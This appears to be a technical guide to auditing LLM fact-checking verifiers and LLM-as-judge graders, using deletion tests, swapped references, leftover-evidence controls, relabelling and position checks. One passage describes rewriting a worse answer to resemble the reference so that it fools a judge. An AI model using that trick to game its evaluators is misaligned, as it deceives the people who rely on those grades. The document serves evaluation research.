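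This check matters most for verifiers trained on a benchmark's own labels, and it only requires training a small classifier on the claims without their evidence. How well claims alone predict the labels varies a lot between benchmarks. In tests by Usmanova and colleagues, claim-only models stayed below 47% on the scientific claims in SciFact, where the best system with evidence reached 70%. On ClimateFEVER, the best claim-only model scored 44.1% and the best system of any kind scored 45%.

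### Deleting what the verifier cites

The baseline shows what a verifier could do from memory, but not what it does when it has a document. Deng and colleagues test this with a procedure they call Fact-Ablated Evaluation:

1. Give the verifier a claim and a document with numbered sentences. It returns a label and the numbers of the sentences that it relied on. This is round 0.
2. Delete those sentences and ask again, using what is left of the document. This is round 1.
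3. Delete whatever the verifier cited in round 1 and ask again. Continue in the same way up to round 4.

In Deng and colleagues' version of the Queen example, sentence 1 supports the claim, so the verifier should answer "not enough information" (NEI) once that sentence is deleted. A Llama model instead kept its verdict, and could justify it only by citing sentence 7, which does not support it. In other cases, verifiers cite no sentence or cite one that does not exist. Deng and colleagues stop after four deletions because accuracy has levelled off by then.

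Throughout the test, accuracy means agreement with the claim's original label. Call it *a*₀ before any deletion and *a*₁ to *a*₄ afterwards. A verifier that depends on its evidence should have a high *a*₀, and its accuracy should then fall to about zero, because it now answers NEI. Three measures summarise the fall:

- *Immediate Sensitivity* (IS) = 1 − *a*₁/*a*₀. This is the share of the initial accuracy that the verifier loses after the first deletion.
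- *End-State Retention* (ER) = 1 − *a*₄/*a*₀. This is the share it has lost by the last round. Despite the name, a high value means that the verifier retained little.
- *Ideal Offset* (IO) = 1 − (*a*₁ + *a*₂ + *a*₃ + *a*₄)/4. This is one minus the average accuracy over the four rounds.

Deng and colleagues multiply all three scores by 100, so an ideal verifier scores 100 on each. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, had an initial accuracy of 83.08% on FEVER and an IS of 43.79, so its accuracy after the first deletion was 83.08 × (1 − 0.4379), or about 46.7%. On nearly half of the claims, it still gave the original label after losing the sentences it had cited for that label. Its ER of 67.85 implies that its accuracy was still 26.7% after the fourth deletion, and its IO of 62.83 implies an average accuracy of 37.2% over the four rounds.

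IO is a poor basis for comparing verifiers because it does not divide by initial accuracy. A verifier that was often wrong at the start gets a better IO even if it ignores the deletions. On Climate-FEVER, initial accuracy was 48.62% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and 69.35% for Llama-3.1-8B. If both had ignored every deletion, Gemini's IO would have been 51 and Llama's 31, though both would have scored 0 on IS and ER.

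The next table gives the results for three verifiers without special training. The accuracies after deletion follow from the published IS and ER.

| Claims | Verifier | Accuracy before | After one deletion | After four | IS | ER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | Llama-3.1-8B | 83.1 | 46.7 | 26.7 | 43.8 | 67.9 |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 87.2 | 39.3 | 19.0 | 54.9 | 78.2 |
| | Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 80.8 | 20.1 | 1.3 | 75.2 | 98.3 |
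| SciFact | Llama-3.1-8B | 82.7 | 43.2 | 5.6 | 47.7 | 93.3 |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 83.4 | 31.0 | 0.8 | 62.8 | 99.1 |
| | Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 77.4 | 18.4 | 1.7 | 76.3 | 97.8 |
| Climate-FEVER | Llama-3.1-8B | 69.4 | 43.6 | 18.8 | 37.1 | 72.9 |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 65.5 | 16.3 | 2.2 | 75.1 | 96.6 |
| | Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 48.6 | 12.8 | 1.5 | 73.7 | 96.8 |
| Check-COVID | Llama-3.1-8B | 83.1 | 45.9 | 6.0 | 44.7 | 92.8 |
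| | GPT-4o-mini | 88.6 | 29.8 | 2.3 | 66.3 | 97.4 |
| | Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 79.9 | 23.3 | 2.9 | 70.9 | 96.4 |

Llama was the least sensitive on every set, with accuracy between 43% and 47% after one deletion. Initial accuracy did not predict this. On FEVER, Llama started two points ahead of Gemini, but after one deletion it gave the original label more than twice as often as Gemini did. The verifiers switched between Supported and Refuted in at most 3% of cases, so nearly all of the lost accuracy comes from verdicts that changed to NEI.

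### Is it memory?

Deng and colleagues conclude that off-the-shelf models rely more on parametric knowledge than on the evidence, and they look for further signs of this in the models' internal activity. The deletion results alone do not support a claim this strong.

Deleting sentences does not change what a model learned in training, so a verdict that came purely from memory should survive the fourth deletion as easily as the first. Most verdicts that survived the first deletion did not survive the fourth. The share that survived fell from 20.1% after one deletion to 1.3% after four for Gemini on FEVER, and from 31.0% to 0.8% for GPT-4o-mini on SciFact. Pure memory can account for a substantial share of verdicts in only three of the twelve rows: Llama and GPT-4o-mini on FEVER, and Llama on Climate-FEVER.

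But memory could still affect the earlier rounds. A model that would label a claim true from memory may accept a vaguely related sentence as support, and answer NEI only when it has no sentences left to cite. The final round would then understate the effect of memory, while the first round overstates it.

The main alternative to recall as an explanation for Llama keeping its verdict is that the documents still contain supporting evidence, in which case keeping the verdict is correct. The procedure deletes only what the verifier cited, and Llama cited 69% of the annotated evidence on FEVER, so about 31% of it remained after the first deletion. The documents may also contain supporting sentences that nobody marked, because annotators usually stop once they have enough to settle a claim. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that leftover evidence makes it hard to tell whether a model is reading the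 documents or recalling the answer.

Leftover evidence does not explain the differences between models. Gemini cited slightly less of the annotated evidence on FEVER than Llama did (67%), so more of it remained after removal, yet Gemini's accuracy fell much further. The contrast is greater on Climate-FEVER, where Gemini cited 38% and Llama 60%. Llama must be deciding on weaker support than Gemini. It may be filling the gaps from memory, or it may have a lower standard for what counts as support. The test can't distinguish between these explanations.

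A third problem is that a verifier can score well on this test just by being cautious. Deng and colleagues left out claims whose correct label is NEI, because those claims come without documents and searching for some would have added errors. Every claim therefore has a definite answer at the start, and NEI is the right answer in every later round. A verifier that is quick to answer NEI loses some initial accuracy but gets a high IS. Gemini on Climate-FEVER looks like an example, since it judged fewer than half of the claims correctly when given the full evidence. Adding NEI claims would show whether a verifier can tell sufficient from insufficient evidence or just abstains often.

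The results also provide little evidence about the strongest current models. The untrained verifiers were two versions of Qwen-2.5 and the three small or inexpensive models in the table, which date from 2024 and 2025. A builder who uses a newer model needs to run the test again.

### Controls for leftover evidence

The most direct control is to replace the whole document with text about something else. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, did this with 300 AVeriTeC claims and four open models. They normally gave the models each claim's annotated evidence mixed with passages written for other claims. In the control, they left out the annotated evidence and kept only the other passages. The models, and the multi-step procedures built from them, still decided 7% to 14% of the claims. Those verdicts can't have come from leftover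 evidence unless a passage written for another claim happened to be relevant.

These figures are far below Llama's 46.7% on FEVER, which suggests that leftover text partly explains why verdicts survive a deletion. The comparison is loose, because the models and claims differ and the AVeriTeC sample deliberately included extra NEI and conflicting claims. An auditor can get a better comparison by running both tests on the same claims with the same verifier. Decisions made without evidence are always errors as verdicts on the text but can be correct about the facts, so Pavlíček and colleagues do not count them as clean errors.

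Another control splits the claims by the verifier's closed-book verdict. Suppose that after the first deletion, a verifier keeps its verdict on 60% of the claims it judged the same way closed-book, and on 20% of the claims it labeled NEI closed-book. Memory is unlikely to explain the 20%, which probably comes from leftover evidence or careless reading. The 40-point difference is a rough estimate of the effect of memory. It is probably too high, because articles about well-known subjects tend to repeat their main facts and so leave more evidence behind.

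*Knowing When the Evidence Is Enough* (2026) applies a similar idea to question answering. It removes questions the model can answer from memory and pairs each remaining question with an unanswerable twin. Its system answered up to 20.6% of the twins without a check on the entities involved, and at most 8.2% with the check. So even after this filtering, a system can answer when it shouldn't because it reads the evidence loosely.

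An auditor can also have other models or people look for supporting sentences that the verifier did not cite. To prepare training data for REAL, their method for teaching verifiers to abstain, Deng and colleagues had three language models mark the supporting sentences in each document and kept those that at least two had marked. An auditor could improve the test by deleting sentences found this way along with the ones the verifier cited. But the three models may also have learned the claim in training, and may therefore mark sentences that do not support it, so people should check a sample of the shortened documents.

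An auditor can also reverse the evidence instead of deleting it. Schuster and colleagues took pairs of claims and evidence from FEVER and, for each pair, wrote a second claim and a second piece of evidence that state the contrary fact. Every claim then appears once with evidence that supports it and once with evidence that refutes it, so a verifier that looks only at the claim can do no better than chance (50%). Three classifiers that scored 81% to 86% on the original pairs scored 56% to 59% on the new ones. With a language model, a reversed passage also creates a knowledge conflict, so if the verdict doesn't change, the model may have ignored the passage or its own knowledge may have overridden it.

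Finally, some verdicts change for no good reason. Pavlíček and colleagues ran the same verifier five times with the passages in a different order, and they use the variation between its answers as the noise level for judging every other difference. As a control for the deletion test, the auditor should also try removing the same number of sentences that the verifier did not cite. If this changes the verdict nearly as often as removing the cited ones, a high IS shows only that the verifier is sensitive to shortened documents.

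The full deletion test takes five verifier calls per claim, and Deng and colleagues recommend it for diagnosis, not routine large-scale use. The closed-book run and the run with unrelated passages take one call each, so an auditor with a limited budget can start with those and run the deletion rounds on only a sample of the claims.

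## Testing a judge by changing the reference answer

A judge is a language model that grades another model's answer. Builders often give it a reference answer, which a benchmark's creators recorded as correct, and ask whether the candidate answer agrees with it. The judge then gives a verdict on the text, using evidence that is only a few words long.

An auditor learns more by replacing the reference answer with a wrong one than by deleting it. Deleting it would leave the judge nothing to compare the candidate answer with, but a judge that relies on the reference should reverse its verdicts when the reference changes. Schuster and colleagues reversed evidence in a similar way to test verifiers. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to thirteen judges in *Judging Against the Reference*.

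### The four pairings

Each test item has a question, two references and two candidate answers. For the question "Where did Queen form?", the original reference is London and the swapped reference could be Liverpool. One candidate matches each reference, so each item gives four reference-candidate pairs, and the correct grade for each pair is known in advance.

| Reference | Candidate answer | Right verdict |
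|---|---|---|
| London (original) | Queen formed in London. | Correct |
| London (original) | Queen formed in Liverpool. | Incorrect |
| Liverpool (swapped) | Queen formed in Liverpool. | Correct |
| Liverpool (swapped) | Queen formed in London. | Incorrect |

An auditor can build and run the test in four steps:

1. Collect questions with short factual answers and note each answer's type, such as person, place or number. Lee and colleagues used 1,000 questions each from NQ-Open (search-engine queries), PopQA and SciQ (science questions), and 452 from FreshQA, whose questions carry a label for how fast their answers change.
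2. Write the swapped references. For a *random swap*, take another answer of the same type from the same dataset. For a *plausible swap*, have a language model write a believable wrong answer. Lee and colleagues used GPT-5 for this, and kept only wrong answers that none of the thirteen judges accepted as true.
3. Write a full-sentence candidate for each reference, and have people check the results. GPT-4o wrote the candidates for Lee and colleagues. Their prompts asked for a paragraph for the original answer and one sentence for the swapped one. It is better to ask for the same length, so that length cannot affect which candidate the judge prefers.
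4. Have the judge grade each pairing separately, with the grading prompt it uses in production. Lee and colleagues used the prompt from OpenAI's SimpleQA benchmark, which counts an answer as correct if it contains the reference's information and does not contradict it.

With *N* questions, the judge gives 2*N* verdicts under the original references and 2*N* under the swapped ones. ACCᵒ is the share of right verdicts in the original set and ACCˢ the share in the swapped set. The reference-polarity accuracy gap (RPAG) is the difference between them:

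RPAG = ACCᵒ − ACCˢ

A judge that always follows the reference has an RPAG of 0. A judge that grades only by its own correct belief scores 100% with the original references and 0% with the swapped ones, so its RPAG is 100 points. But a judge that rejects every answer also has an RPAG of 0, because it scores 50% both times, so an auditor has to report ACCᵒ as well.

### How far accuracy fell

All the judges did well with the original references, and the seven in Lee and colleagues' main results had accuracies from 84.7% to 100%. On SciQ with random swaps, accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8% for GPT-4o, from 99.0% to 85.2% for Qwen-3-30B with thinking (which writes out its reasoning first), and from 97.6% to 95.3% for GPT-5. The next table gives the RPAG in points for random (R) and plausible (P) swaps.

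| Judge | NQ-Open R | SciQ R | PopQA R | FreshQA R | NQ-Open P | SciQ P | PopQA P | FreshQA P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 33.4 | 59.8 | 13.5 | 26.2 | 3.5 | 13.2 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 30.4 | 49.3 | 11.2 | 24.1 | 3.2 | 16.5 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 24.2 | 57.6 | 7.3 | 16.2 | 5.3 | 15.7 | 0.3 | 2.0 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 28.9 | 49.3 | 13.0 | 28.4 | 5.8 | 19.1 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
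| Qwen-3-30B, thinking | 7.2 | 13.8 | 1.9 | 3.8 | 2.1 | 3.5 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| GPT-4o | 37.3 | 48.7 | 27.1 | 32.8 | 13.0 | 22.0 | 10.9 | 8.4 |
| GPT-5 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 |

Random swaps lowered judges' performance much more than plausible ones. One random swap changed the reference answer for the best goalkeeper of the 2006 World Cup to Joyce John II, who was not a footballer. *Task Matters* found no such consistent pattern for passages. When models had to answer from the passage alone, implausible passages lowered performance more for some models, and plausible passages did so for others.

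The datasets also differ, and Lee and colleagues suggest two reasons. Many PopQA questions ask "who", so a wrong name still makes sense as an answer. SciQ asks for exact scientific facts that do not change, and the judges probably know them well.

Larger models did not reliably do better. With random swaps on NQ-Open, Qwen-2.5-32B had a gap of 30.4 points, compared with 23.7 for the smaller Qwen-2.5-7B. Thinking helped more, cutting Qwen-3-30B's gap on the same test from 28.9 points to 7.2.

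### What a score near 50% means

GPT-4o's 49.8% could come from guessing, accepting every candidate, or rejecting every candidate. With a swapped reference, half the candidates match it and half give the original answer, so each would be right about half the time. A judge that grades purely by its own belief would accept the original answer and reject the one that matches the reference, so it would score 0.

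Lee and colleagues' breakdown by pairing shows which of these is happening. The table below uses this breakdown to give the share of candidates that each judge accepted on SciQ with random swaps, when the judge saw the swapped reference. The first four rows are imaginary judges, for comparison.

| Judge | Accepts the answer that matches the swapped reference | Accepts the original answer |
|---|---|---|
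| *Follows the reference* | 100 | 0 |
| *Rejects everything* | 0 | 0 |
| *Accepts everything* | 100 | 100 |
| *Grades by belief* | 0 | 100 |
| GPT-4o | 14.0 | 14.5 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 14.7 | 16.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 30.3 | 57.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 47.1 | 76.9 |
| Qwen-3-4B, thinking | 92.7 | 76.0 |
| Qwen-3-30B, thinking | 94.4 | 25.4 |
| GPT-5 | 98.8 | 8.2 |

GPT-4o rejected nearly every answer. It usually rejected the original answer, correctly, because the reference contradicted it. It also rejected the answer that matched the reference, presumably because that answer conflicted with its own knowledge. GPT-4o apparently accepted an answer only if it agreed with both the reference and the model's knowledge, which is impossible when the two conflict.

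Qwen-2.5-72B came closer to grading by belief. It accepted the original answer more than three quarters of the time, even though its prompt gave a different reference answer. Qwen-3-4B with thinking made a different mistake, accepting most answers that matched either the original answer or the reference in its prompt. GPT-5 made few errors, mostly of this second kind.

Changing the prompt can move a judge from one pattern to another. With a different published grading prompt, GPT-4o's accuracy gap on the same questions rose from 48.7 points to 74.3. Its accuracy with swapped references was therefore below 26%, so it must often have accepted the original answer.

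When a judge rejects both candidates, its verdict also hardly depends on the answer under review. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a similar problem with rubrics (written grading criteria). For each pair of responses, a model wrote one meant to meet the rubric and one meant to break it, and a small judge, Qwen2.5-7B, graded both. The judge correctly reversed its verdict in only 37.7% of pairs, though some responses may not have met or broken the rubric as intended.

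### Is the judge's belief the cause?

Lee and colleagues tested this on the questions where a judge's closed-book answer differed from the original reference. They used that answer, which reflects the judge's own belief, as the swapped reference. The gap on NQ-Open nearly disappeared. They conclude that judges grade reliably when the reference does not contradict their beliefs.

The result does show that judges can grade by a false reference if they believe it. On these questions, though, the original reference contradicts what the judge believes. If any conflict with belief were enough to cause errors, the judges should have done worse with the original references than with the swapped ones, but they did about equally well with both.

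The likely explanation is that these beliefs were weak, and the judge gave them up when it saw the right answer, much as Wu and colleagues' models did when they read a correct passage. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) had already reported that models could use a reference to grade questions they had answered wrongly themselves. So the judge seems to fail only when the reference contradicts something it knows well.

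Two further comparisons fit this account. FreshQA sorts its questions by whether the answer never changes, changes slowly or changes fast. The gap was largest for facts that never change and small for those that change fast, about which a judge is likely to be less sure. Lee and colleagues also replaced people's names with either very famous or very obscure ones, ranked by Wikipedia page views, and the famous names produced much larger gaps in every judge. A model can easily tell that Elizabeth II was not the best goalkeeper of the 2006 World Cup, but it may know nothing about Izumi Iimura. In this comparison the false answer is well known, whereas in Jeripity Venkata's experiment the subject of the question was.

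The judges' written reasoning gives more direct evidence. Lee and colleagues read 50 cases that GPT-4o had graded correctly until the prompt asked it to reason step by step. In one, the question asks for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, and both the reference and the candidate give Bing Russell. GPT-4o's reasoning states that the reference is wrong and that the answer should be Shere Khan, and it rejects the candidate. GPT-4o overruled the reference in this way in all 50 cases. They were not a random sample, since all were cases where reasoning had led to a wrong grade, but they do rule out misreading as the explanation for those errors. Lee and colleagues tried several prompt changes, including asking for reasoning, and none closed the gap.

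### Newer judges

Sun, Bai and Dredze suspect that the problem is not disappearing, although GPT-5's small gaps could mean that it is. While preparing the experiments in *Task Matters*, they noticed that a judge's own knowledge was distorting its grades, so they switched most of their tasks to multiple choice to avoid using a judge.

They then checked GPT-4o as a judge on 50 free-text answers, which two human annotators also graded as correct, partially correct or incorrect. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.90 between the two annotators and 0.79 on average between GPT-4o and an annotator. Sun, Bai and Dredze give an example in which the question is whether you can treat a toothache at home and the reference answer is "Yes". The model under test repeated advice from a false passage it had been given, including polishing the tooth with sandpaper and applying motor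 oil. GPT-4o interpreted the answer as a yes but marked it incorrect because the advice was dangerous.

This is weak evidence of a general bias. With only 50 cases, a few disagreements could account for much of the difference in kappa. The toothache verdict may also reflect GPT-4o's training to avoid harmful advice more than its knowledge about teeth.

Sun, Bai and Dredze also warn that stronger models may make worse judges, citing GPT-5.2, but they infer this from its results on other tasks and did not test it as a judge. Those results are mixed. GPT-5.2 often followed plausible passages that it had been told to ignore, and a judge with that habit would follow a swapped reference. But when told to use only the passage, it did worse on implausible passages than on passages that agreed with what it knew, which supports the warning. Grading against a reference of a few words is easier than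 working only from a passage, which may be why GPT-5 did so well on it.

For judges released in 2026, the closest evidence comes from a different task. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026) had nine open models turn structured facts about Czech and Slovak subjects into sentences. Some facts were true, and others had false names, dates or places swapped in. The judges rated from 1 to 5 how faithful each sentence was to the supplied facts, whether or not those facts were true.

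Kimi K3 scored sentences about false facts 0.049 points lower than sentences about true ones. On the same sentences, DeepSeek V4 Pro's scores showed a gap of 0.177 points. Anyone using only DeepSeek as the judge would have concluded that the models writing the sentences were more reluctant to state false facts than Kimi's scores suggest.

Human ratings of 648 sentences showed that even Kimi favoured true content. It scored sentences about true facts 0.35 points above the human raters and sentences about false facts only 0.16 above. The 0.19-point difference is nearly four times the penalty measured with Kimi as the judge. Kochelka and colleagues conclude that they cannot cleanly separate any effect of belief on the writers from the judge's bias. Claude Opus 5 agreed best with the human raters, but running it on all the sentences was too expensive.

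These differences are much smaller than GPT-4o's on SciQ, but the two tests are hard to compare because a judge has fewer firm beliefs about obscure Czech and Slovak facts. When Kochelka and colleagues asked Kimi and DeepSeek to classify the sentences, neither could reliably tell which came from false facts.

### Judges that trust the supplied material too much

Other supplied material can have the opposite effect and lead a judge to miss an error it would otherwise have caught. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) gave four judges answers that cited internet standards and asked whether each cited document was still in force on a given date. The judges saw the titles, dates and abstracts of the old and new documents, and in some runs also a line from a record of which documents had replaced which.

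Shah, Kakade and Patel removed half of the replacements from the record, so it wrongly listed the older documents as "in force". This affected 24 answers that cited a replaced document. The table shows how many of these answers each judge caught.

| Judge | Texts alone | Texts and incomplete record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

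Rewording the line to "no replacement recorded", which was true, did not help. Presenting the line as an unverified note restored most of the lost catches for every judge except Gemma, along with some false alarms.

Shah and colleagues contrast this with Lee and colleagues' finding that judges often ignore a wrong reference. The strength of the judge's belief may explain the difference. A judge that has memorised a scientific fact has a firm belief to weigh against the reference, but the judges here had to infer from two abstracts that one document replaced another. The label also matters, since the same line had less influence when it came with a warning that nobody had verified it.

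A judge that follows its reference also makes errors when the reference is incomplete. In tests for *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), grading against references wrongly accepted 5 of 624 answers and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references left out acceptable answers. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports that a reference helps when only one answer is acceptable. On 500 such pairs, it raised a judge's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on correct and on incorrect answers) from 0.645 to 0.919. In summarisation, where many summaries are acceptable, a reference summary led the judge to object to more correct sentences, although the increase was statistically significant under only one of two scoring methods.

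A writer can also exploit a judge's trust in its reference. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Curse of Knowledge*, had judges compare pairs of answers. On ordinary pairs, a reference raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy from 69.2% to 74.0%. When a language model had rewritten the worse answer to resemble the reference, giving the judge that reference lowered its accuracy by 1.7 points. Li and colleagues found reasoning models more vulnerable to such rewriting, and thinking made the Qwen-3 judges more faithful to swapped references. Both results would follow if reasoning made judges rely more on the reference, whether or not they should.

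Leaving out the reference does not solve the problem, because judges without one tend to accept wrong answers, as Chalamalasetti and Vajjala (2026) found in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*. Adding a reference changed up to 85% of verdicts in some settings, and the changes generally agreed with human graders. A judge can also answer the question first and use that answer as the reference, but *Do Before You Judge* (2025) reports that this makes grading worse whenever the judge's answer is wrong, because the judge penalises correct answers.

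### When the reference is newer than the judge

Conflicts of this kind arise in real benchmarks when a fact changes after the judge's training and someone updates the reference. A biased judge then marks down systems that give the current answer and may credit systems that give the old one.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, and the answers to 100 of them have changed since the judges were trained. One system looks up current facts and gets all 100 right, while another gives the old answers. Both are right on 720 of the other 900 questions, so their true scores are 82% and 72%. The table shows the scores each system would get from three judges that grade the other 900 perfectly and treat the 100 changed answers as they treated swapped references on FreshQA.

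| Judge | Type of swap | Up-to-date system | Outdated system |
|---|---|---|---|
| *True score* | | 82.0 | 72.0 |
| GPT-5 | Random | 81.9 | 72.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | Random | 79.9 | 74.4 |
| GPT-4o | Plausible | 80.0 | 72.1 |
| GPT-4o | Random | 75.5 | 72.6 |

The plausible swaps are probably the better guide, because a real update usually replaces one believable answer with another, such as one office holder with the next. With GPT-4o as the judge, the up-to-date system would lose two of its ten points of advantage under plausible swaps and about seven under random swaps. The result could be worse for a fact that had stood for decades before it changed, since the judges followed the swapped reference least often on stable facts. At Qwen-2.5-72B's rates on SciQ with random swaps, the outdated system would score higher than the up-to-date one, 79.7% to 76.7%.

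The swapped-reference test therefore measures how a judge handles a conflict, not how often conflicts occur. Lee and colleagues defend their artificial swaps by arguing that a judge should follow the reference, however odd it looks. They tested only question answering and say their results do not establish the same failure in summarisation or fact verification.

Conflicts between a judge's own knowledge and the reference may be rare on an ordinary benchmark. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) reports a manual check of 30 of Gemini-2.5-Flash's verdicts that found one error, in which the judge had ignored the reference and relied on its own knowledge. The question was the ambiguous "The cat in the hat boy and girl?", and the candidate had correctly answered a more obvious reading than the one behind the reference. If the judge had followed the reference, it would have matched the benchmark's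 label but marked a reasonable answer wrong.

An auditor can look for the bias in existing results without swapping any references. A simple program can list the answers that contain the reference word for word but that the judge marked incorrect. Some of these verdicts will be correct, for instance when the answer goes on to contradict itself, so a person should read the listed answers. This search misses outdated answers that the judge accepted. The auditor can find those by searching for accepted answers that match one of the benchmark's earlier references instead of the current one.

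## Telling a misread passage from an overruled one

The tests above measure how often a verifier or judge departs from its evidence, but they don't show why it got a particular claim wrong, and the fix depends on the cause. An auditor can often find the cause by comparing the verifier's belief about the claim, its reading of the passage and its final verdict. An apparent error may be due to a wrong label, so the auditor checks the labels first.

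### Checking the labels

Some apparent errors are mistakes in the benchmark. Seo, Han and colleagues looked for such mistakes in 1,749 items from 14 fact-checking benchmarks (*Verifying the Verifiers*, 2025). Each item pairs a document with a statement and has a human label for whether the document supports the statement.

Four language models judged every item, and at least one model disagreed with the label on 40% of the items. Model judges then checked whether the explanations for these disagreements covered the whole statement, took only sound steps, and reached a conclusion that followed. People read the 344 items that passed every check and decided that the label was wrong in 117, the item was ambiguous in 159, and the model was wrong in 68.

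Wrong labels and ambiguous items therefore made up about 16% of the collection but 80% of the disagreements that people read. These should make up a smaller share of an ordinary set of errors, because the filter kept only disagreements with a convincing explanation. The 16% is probably too low, since nobody reread the items on which all four models agreed with the label.

About a fifth of the ambiguous items depended on knowledge that the document did not contain. In one, a model accepted a statement because it knew that "Red Devils" is a nickname for Manchester United, while an annotator who didn't know the nickname might reject it. The model did use parametric knowledge, but few people would call the result an error. A builder has to decide how much such background knowledge the verifier may use.

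Two people should therefore relabel each error before anyone looks for its cause, preferably without seeing the verifier's verdict. Seo and colleagues' two annotators saw the models' reasoning, which may have influenced their labels. Even so, they agreed on only 52.4% of the items in the first round. Each item took about four minutes, so relabeling 100 errors would take two people about 13 hours combined.

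### Four records for each error

For every error that survives relabelling, the auditor collects four things:

1. *The closed-book verdict.* Ask several times, and record "undecided" if the answers differ.
2. *The final verdict.* Use the production prompt without changes.
3. *A quotation.* In a new conversation, show the verifier the claim and exactly the same evidence, and ask it to copy out the sentence that bears most directly on the claim. A program can check that the sentence is really in the evidence.
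4. *A restatement.* Ask the verifier to put that sentence in its own words, without judging the claim.

The cases in the next table are invented. In each one, the claim is "Queen formed in London" and the right verdict is Supported. Sentence 1 of the evidence is the earlier passage about Roger Taylor growing up in Cornwall and forming Queen in London, and sentence 2 is "The band later recorded in Montreux".

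| Invented case | Closed-book verdict | Quotation | Restatement | Final verdict | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Refuted | Not in the evidence | Queen formed in Liverpool | Refuted | Ignoring |
| B | Undecided | Sentence 1 | Queen formed in Cornwall | Refuted | Misreading |
| C | Refuted | Sentence 1 | Queen formed in London | Refuted | Overruling or ignoring |
| D | Refuted | Sentence 1 | Queen formed in Cornwall | Refuted | Misreading, perhaps because of the belief |
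| E | Supported | Sentence 1 | Queen formed in London | Refuted | A slip between reasoning and label |
| F | Undecided | Sentence 2 | Queen recorded in Montreux | NEI | Missing the relevant sentence |

Case E resembles the Labor Day error, in which the verifier's reasoning was right but the label was wrong. The table covers only true evidence, so it omits verifiers misled by a false passage. Such a verifier would give the right closed-book verdict, quote and restate the passage accurately, and then follow it in the final verdict.

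Case C needs another test. A correct restatement in a new conversation shows that the verifier can read the sentence, but it may not have used the sentence to reach its verdict. The auditor can rerun the production prompt with different evidence, such as an unrelated passage and a longer one that explains how and where the band formed. If the verdict is Refuted every time, the verifier is probably ignoring its evidence. If the longer passage changes the verdict, the verifier was weighing the original evidence and overruling it.

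In case D, the belief may have caused the misreading. The auditor can check by replacing Queen and its members with invented names in both the claim and the evidence, since the verifier has no beliefs about an invented band. If it now reads the sentence correctly, its belief contributed to the error. If it still places the band in Cornwall, the sentence's wording is causing the error. Each of these reruns needs several repetitions, because a single verdict can change by chance.

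### Evidence lost in a long prompt

An auditor can mistake Case F for overruling. Suppose the deciding sentence is in the middle of a long prompt and the verifier misses it. If the auditor then shows the verifier only that sentence, the verifier will restate it correctly, and the auditor will wrongly conclude that the verifier had understood the evidence and overruled it. The quotation step therefore has to use the full evidence in its original order.

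Bernardelle and colleagues measured how much accuracy depends on the length of the prompt and the position of the evidence in it. They placed the annotated evidence at eleven points in prompts of four lengths, from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens (words or parts of words), and filled the rest with unrelated text from Wikipedia's article on the llama. The table gives accuracy on FEVEROUS for three of their five models. Each range runs from the lowest to the highest accuracy across the four prompt lengths.

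| Model | Claim only | Evidence without filler | Evidence at the start | In the middle | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62% | 82% | 69–75% | 52–63% | 67–76% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62% | 82% | 83–84% | 71–83% | 79–82% |
| Qwen3-32B | 64% | 82% | 80–84% | 76–83% | 70–81% |

All three models did equally well with the evidence alone, but Qwen2.5-7B lost most of the benefit when the evidence was in the middle of a long prompt. At 16,384 tokens it scored 52%, which is close to chance. It scored about 62% with no evidence, so it should have scored about the same if it had gone back to its own beliefs. The long prompt must therefore have caused errors that those beliefs don't explain.

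The effect was larger on ClimateFEVER. With the evidence four fifths of the way through the longest prompt, Qwen2.5-7B scored 33%, compared with 75% when given the claim alone. Longer prompts lowered accuracy on average, but both Qwen3 models did worst at 4,096 tokens and partly recovered at 8,192.

These are small or medium-sized open models, and newer ones may do better. The filler was also easy to recognise as irrelevant, whereas search results are usually about the claim's subject and so may be more distracting.

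To check for a position effect, the auditor can move the deciding sentence to the start of the evidence and leave everything else in place. A corrected verdict suggests that the verifier had missed the sentence. The move may also make the verifier give the sentence more weight, so the auditor should also try it on claims where the closed-book verdict is undecided, since an improvement there can't come from weakening a belief.

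### Correct readings and wrong verdicts

In Case C, a verifier must read its evidence correctly and then decide against it. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, found that judges often do something similar when the evidence points both ways. The judges checked 150 AVeriTeC claims that annotators had labelled as having conflicting evidence, and could return Conflicting as well as the three usual labels. Although the prompt included an instruction not to reduce mixed evidence to one side and three worked examples, four judges returned Supported or Refuted on 21% to 48% of the claims.

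One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia (a lack of oxygen). The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. In an earlier run, a panel of three models returned Refuted with an average confidence of 0.96.

Xu then asked each judge, in a new conversation, whether the same evidence contained both material support and material refutation. The judge had to quote a passage for each side. GPT-5.6 Terra found both sides on 29 of the 44 claims where it had earlier returned only one, and Claude Sonnet 5 on 28 of 45. When asked directly, each judge recognised the conflict in about two thirds of these cases and missed it in the rest.

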